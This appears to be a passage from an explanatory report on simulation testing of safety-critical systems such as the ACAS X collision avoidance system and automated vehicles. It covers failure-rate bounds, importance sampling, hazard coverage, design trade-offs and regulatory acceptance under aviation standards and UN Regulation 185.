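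### What 10,000 runs without a failure establish

Independent random sampling does give a limit on the failure rate, even when nothing fails. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

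p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 runs produce no failures, analysts can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 runs. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure.

A system can complete every simulated run without a failure and still be dangerous. In random simulation, ACAS X failed at a rate of 0.000174 per encounter. A system with that failure rate would complete 10,000 runs without a failure about 18% of the time. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion, analysts would need three billion runs without a failure, which would take well over a year on Stroeve's desktop computer.

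Simulation runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only if the runs are independent and come from a distribution that matches real use. Ten thousand small variations on one encounter do not count as 10,000 independent runs. The limit also covers only the simulated conditions. If every simulated pilot responds after five seconds, 10,000 runs without a failure put no limit on the failure rate when pilots respond later.

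Repeating the test until the system passes also invalidates the limit. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 0.0003, so it has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers respond to each failed test with a fix that makes no difference and test again, the system will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance how many tests it will run and reporting all of them.

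### Correcting for deliberately biased sampling

In importance sampling, the weight that corrects for the bias is a run's probability in real operation, *p*, divided by its probability in the test, *q*. The estimate is:

rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose one crew in 100 is watching the wrong aircraft when an advisory arrives, and analysts simulate such a crew in half of 10,000 runs. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each run with an attentive crew has 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 400 of the 5,000 runs with a mistaken crew end in a near mid-air collision and none of the others do, the raw failure rate is 400 / 10,000 = 4%, and the corrected rate is 400 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.08%.

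Plain random sampling would have simulated about 100 mistaken crews and produced about eight failures. An estimate based on eight failures typically varies by about 35% from one test to the next, while an estimate based on 400 failures varies by about 5%.

The gain applies only to the danger that analysts already suspected, and weighting cannot correct for a condition that the test never includes. For the 5,000 attentive crews, none of which failed, the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0006, almost as large as the whole estimate of 0.0008. A single failure among them would have added about 0.0002 to the estimate. The estimate also depends on how common the mistake is assumed to be. If three crews in 100 make it, the rate triples to 0.0024.

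Analysts can't correct the results of a tree search in this way. The search chooses each run based on earlier results, and nobody knows the probability *q* that it would reach a particular failure.

### The study of air traffic hazards

A failure rate from a simulation leaves out every hazard that the simulation cannot represent. *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis* (Blom, Stroeve and Bosse, 2013) examined how many such hazards there might be in air traffic. Since 1995, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR had collected more than 4,000 hazards from its safety studies, largely through brainstorming sessions with pilots, controllers and other experts. Removing repeats and details of particular airports left 525, of which 234 concern the performance of pilots or controllers. In one, controllers get so used to a new system that they find it hard to work without it.

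The team randomly selected about half of the 525 and looked for model constructs that could represent them. A construct is a reusable part of a simulation, such as a rule for how a pilot's trust in a system changes. The analysts judged each hazard by reasoning about how a model would behave, which they call "mental simulation", and did not run the models on a computer. They added constructs in three stages:

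| Constructs available | Represented well | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 already used in NLR's safety studies | 58% | 11% | 30% |
| 11 more from a university research group | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| 14 more devised for the remaining hazards | 92% | 6% | Less than 3% |

Together, the 38 constructs can at least partly represent more than 97% of the hazards. The most useful one, which applies to 41% of the hazards, tracks what each person and machine believes about the others.

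The 97% figure is a poor guide to hazards outside the set, because the team devised the last 14 constructs to fit hazards that the others had missed, which almost guaranteed a high figure. Ten of those 14 apply to only one hazard each. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule of thumb, divides the number of items seen only once by the sample size. Here, that is 10 out of about 266 hazards, which suggests that roughly 4% of further hazards from the same source would need a new construct.

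The other half of the hazards, which the team set aside for later validation, would provide a fairer test. The 58% in the first row may be closer to how an existing set of models would perform on hazards it was not built for. Neither figure applies to hazards that no expert mentioned in a brainstorming session, because those are in neither half.

Another way to handle a hazard that the model omits is to estimate how much the omission could change the calculated risk and widen the uncertainty accordingly, as Blom and colleagues do. This prevents analysts from treating the hazard as harmless, but it can't reveal a danger that arises only when the hazard interacts with the rest of the system.

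### Coverage as a reason to stop

Analysts can measure how much of a list or range their tests have covered, and stop when the figure is high enough. What a high figure means depends on what they count:

| What analysts count | What full coverage means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The tests include every interval of every range | Combinations, values within an interval, and conditions that are not parameters |
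| Situations | The tests include every known type of encounter | Types missing from the records, and unusual versions of familiar types |
| Unsafe control actions | The tests try to produce every entry in the hazard analysis | Entries nobody wrote, and causes nobody simulated |

Parameter coverage is the weakest reason to stop testing, because the figure depends on how finely analysts divide each parameter's range. Five runs with delays of 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22 seconds cover all of the five-second intervals between 0 and 25 seconds, but only 20% of the one-second intervals.

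Situation coverage can at least be compared with real-world data. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose measures of whether scenarios collected from driving data cover the relevant aspects of the conditions for which a vehicle is designed. These measures guard against testing only the encounters that engineers find interesting. They are less helpful with a new system, because data recorded before its introduction don't include the situations it will create.

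Coverage of unsafe control actions is the best evidence that analysts have not overlooked a danger they already identified. It can be misleading if analysts count an unsafe control action as covered after a single run. UCA-1 can occur because the crew watches the wrong aircraft, the advisory arrives late, or a controller contradicts it. A fix for one cause may do nothing about the others, so analysts should count coverage separately for each pair of an unsafe control action and a loss scenario.

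None of the three translates into a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues stress that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage. A reasonable stopping rule therefore combines several conditions that the team sets before testing. For example, the team might stop once the tests have covered every pair of unsafe control action and loss scenario, a different search method with new random numbers has found only familiar kinds of failure, and a random sample of a fixed size has met the target rate. Meeting these conditions shows that more runs of the same simulation are unlikely to be the best use of the team's time and that better models or field data may reveal more, though the search may still be incomplete.

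### From a finding to a design change

In the steep climbing turn from the ACAS X stress tests, the system alerted the crews too late. After a search finds a failure like this, engineers might respond as follows.

Analysts first replay the simulated encounter with the same program and random numbers, then check that the failure still occurs after small changes. If it disappears when an aircraft's climb rate changes by 1%, it may be an effect of the simulator's one-second time steps.

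Next, the engineers ask pilots and controllers whether the scenario could happen. *Agent-based modelling and mental simulation for resilience engineering in air transport* (Stroeve and Everdij, 2017) describes workshops in which experienced operators identify the disturbances they face and explain how they deal with them. Pilots could say which aircraft climb at 4,800 feet per minute in a turn, and controllers could say whether they would have kept the two aircraft apart. Their answers might reveal a defence that the model lacks, such as crews reducing their climb rate after the earlier traffic alert. Operators are less reliable at judging how often something happens, so the engineers would check its frequency against radar records.

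The engineers then group the failure with its duplicates, since the 28 failures specific to ACAS X came from only ten starting situations. They can test a group by checking whether one change would prevent every failure in it.

Analysts trace the cause by rerunning the encounter with one thing changed at a time. They remove the turn, slow the climb, make the pilots respond faster or issue the advisory earlier. If an earlier advisory alone prevents the near mid-air collision, alert timing is a promising thing to change.

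But alerting earlier in every encounter would produce more nuisance alerts, and crews who receive many of these may stop following them. Suppose crews follow 90% of advisories. Of encounters that would otherwise end in a near mid-air collision, 3% still do when the crew follows the advisory, and all do when it doesn't. The overall share is:

0.90 × 3% + 0.10 × 100% = 12.7%

If earlier alerts reduce the 3% to 2%, the share falls to 11.8%. But if the extra alerts also lower compliance from 90% to 89%, it becomes:

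0.89 × 2% + 0.11 × 100% ≈ 12.8%

Losing one percentage point of compliance cancels the benefit. These figures are invented, but they show why a simulation with a fixed compliance rate would favour the wrong design. On these numbers, the engineers should try earlier alerts only when an aircraft is climbing steeply in a turn, not in all encounters. This adds few nuisance alerts because such encounters are uncommon.

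Real designers face the same choice with many more variables. Katz and colleagues report that engineers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between measuring its performance in simulation and adjusting its logic. Regulators, manufacturers and pilot associations may weigh safety against alerts differently, so Katz and colleagues recommend methods that infer the balance stakeholders want.

The finding also belongs in the hazard analysis:

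> UCA-2: The collision avoidance system issues an advisory too late when either aircraft is climbing at more than 80 feet per second in a turn. [H-1]

The analysts also have to revisit UCA-1, because needless advisories are among the causes in its loss scenario. If the change affects the crew's procedures, it may create new unsafe control actions.

Finally, the engineers test the fix and look for side effects. They rerun the old failures to see whether the fix works, and simulate a random sample of realistic traffic to measure how it changes the rates of collisions and alerts. They also need to run a new directed search, because the new logic may fail in encounters that the old logic handled. Katz and colleagues note that any change to the rules of TCAS can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are difficult to predict.

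Engineers can then use field data to test the assumptions behind the decision. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory, and a US programme combines these reports with data on nearby aircraft. If real crews ignore more advisories than the simulated crews did, the engineers have to reconsider the trade-off.

### What aviation regulators accept

Simulation is central to approving collision avoidance systems, but it is not enough on its own. The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues report that this measure is accepted internationally. During development, the design team presents its simulation results on safety and alerting to the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The committees of both bodies include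 regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilot and controller unions. Other organisations often evaluate the system independently.

The committees then publish a standard that contains the required performance, the tests and the logic, which for ACAS X is program code. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, tell manufacturers how to implement the standard, and each manufacturer must show that its equipment and installation comply. ACAS Xa also flew across the United States for nine months before deployment. Even after so much simulation, these flights revealed problems with its traffic alerts and tracking that needed correction.

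This process suits a system in which every manufacturer installs the same logic and changes are infrequent. It suits an AI system less well if the developer retrains it every few months, because a limit such as 3/n applies only to the version tested. Katz and colleagues expect systems with learned components to need new approval processes that consider the wider system in which they operate.

### What regulators of automated driving accept

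On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One part, draft Regulation 185, still needs formal adoption. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on July 28, and it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months.

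The rules accept simulation as one of three kinds of test evidence. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a companion global regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case, and monitoring after deployment. A June proposal to amend the texts, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would make manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

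Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185's coverage requirements. A manufacturer must explain how it selected scenarios to give "reasonable coverage" of the vehicle's intended operating conditions and their boundaries, and state the metrics and targets it used. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. Assessors judge the combined coverage of all three kinds of testing, so track evidence can fill a gap in simulation coverage.

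Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement. Its claim that miles driven are not evidence goes too far, since real-world testing remains one of the three kinds. The quoted passages set no numerical target and do not require a failure rate with a confidence limit. Two manufacturers could both report full coverage using different metrics, and assessors would have to judge whether each metric was reasonable.

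The European Union's type-approval law for automated driving already includes criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains, and guidance from the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has an appendix on assessing their credibility. In the United States, the road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft global regulation and on how it might relate to future domestic action.

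A separate United Nations regulation, not Regulation 185, covers driver assistance, in which a person and the car control the vehicle together. These systems help to steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and watches the road at all times. The regulation also sets out principles for judging whether simulations are credible. A simulation of these systems must model the driver accurately as well as the brakes and sensors, because the result also depends on how the simulated driver watches, trusts and overrides the car.

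Some tests of human intervention are still very simple. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The tests place a small object at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve on a ramp. To test a takeover from inside the car, someone uses the controls while the car is driving itself, and the car must then continue according to its manufacturer's declared strategy. The approval authority can ask for more scenarios, but the listed steps do not vary the timing of the intervention, how hard the person brakes or steers, or what they expect the car to do.
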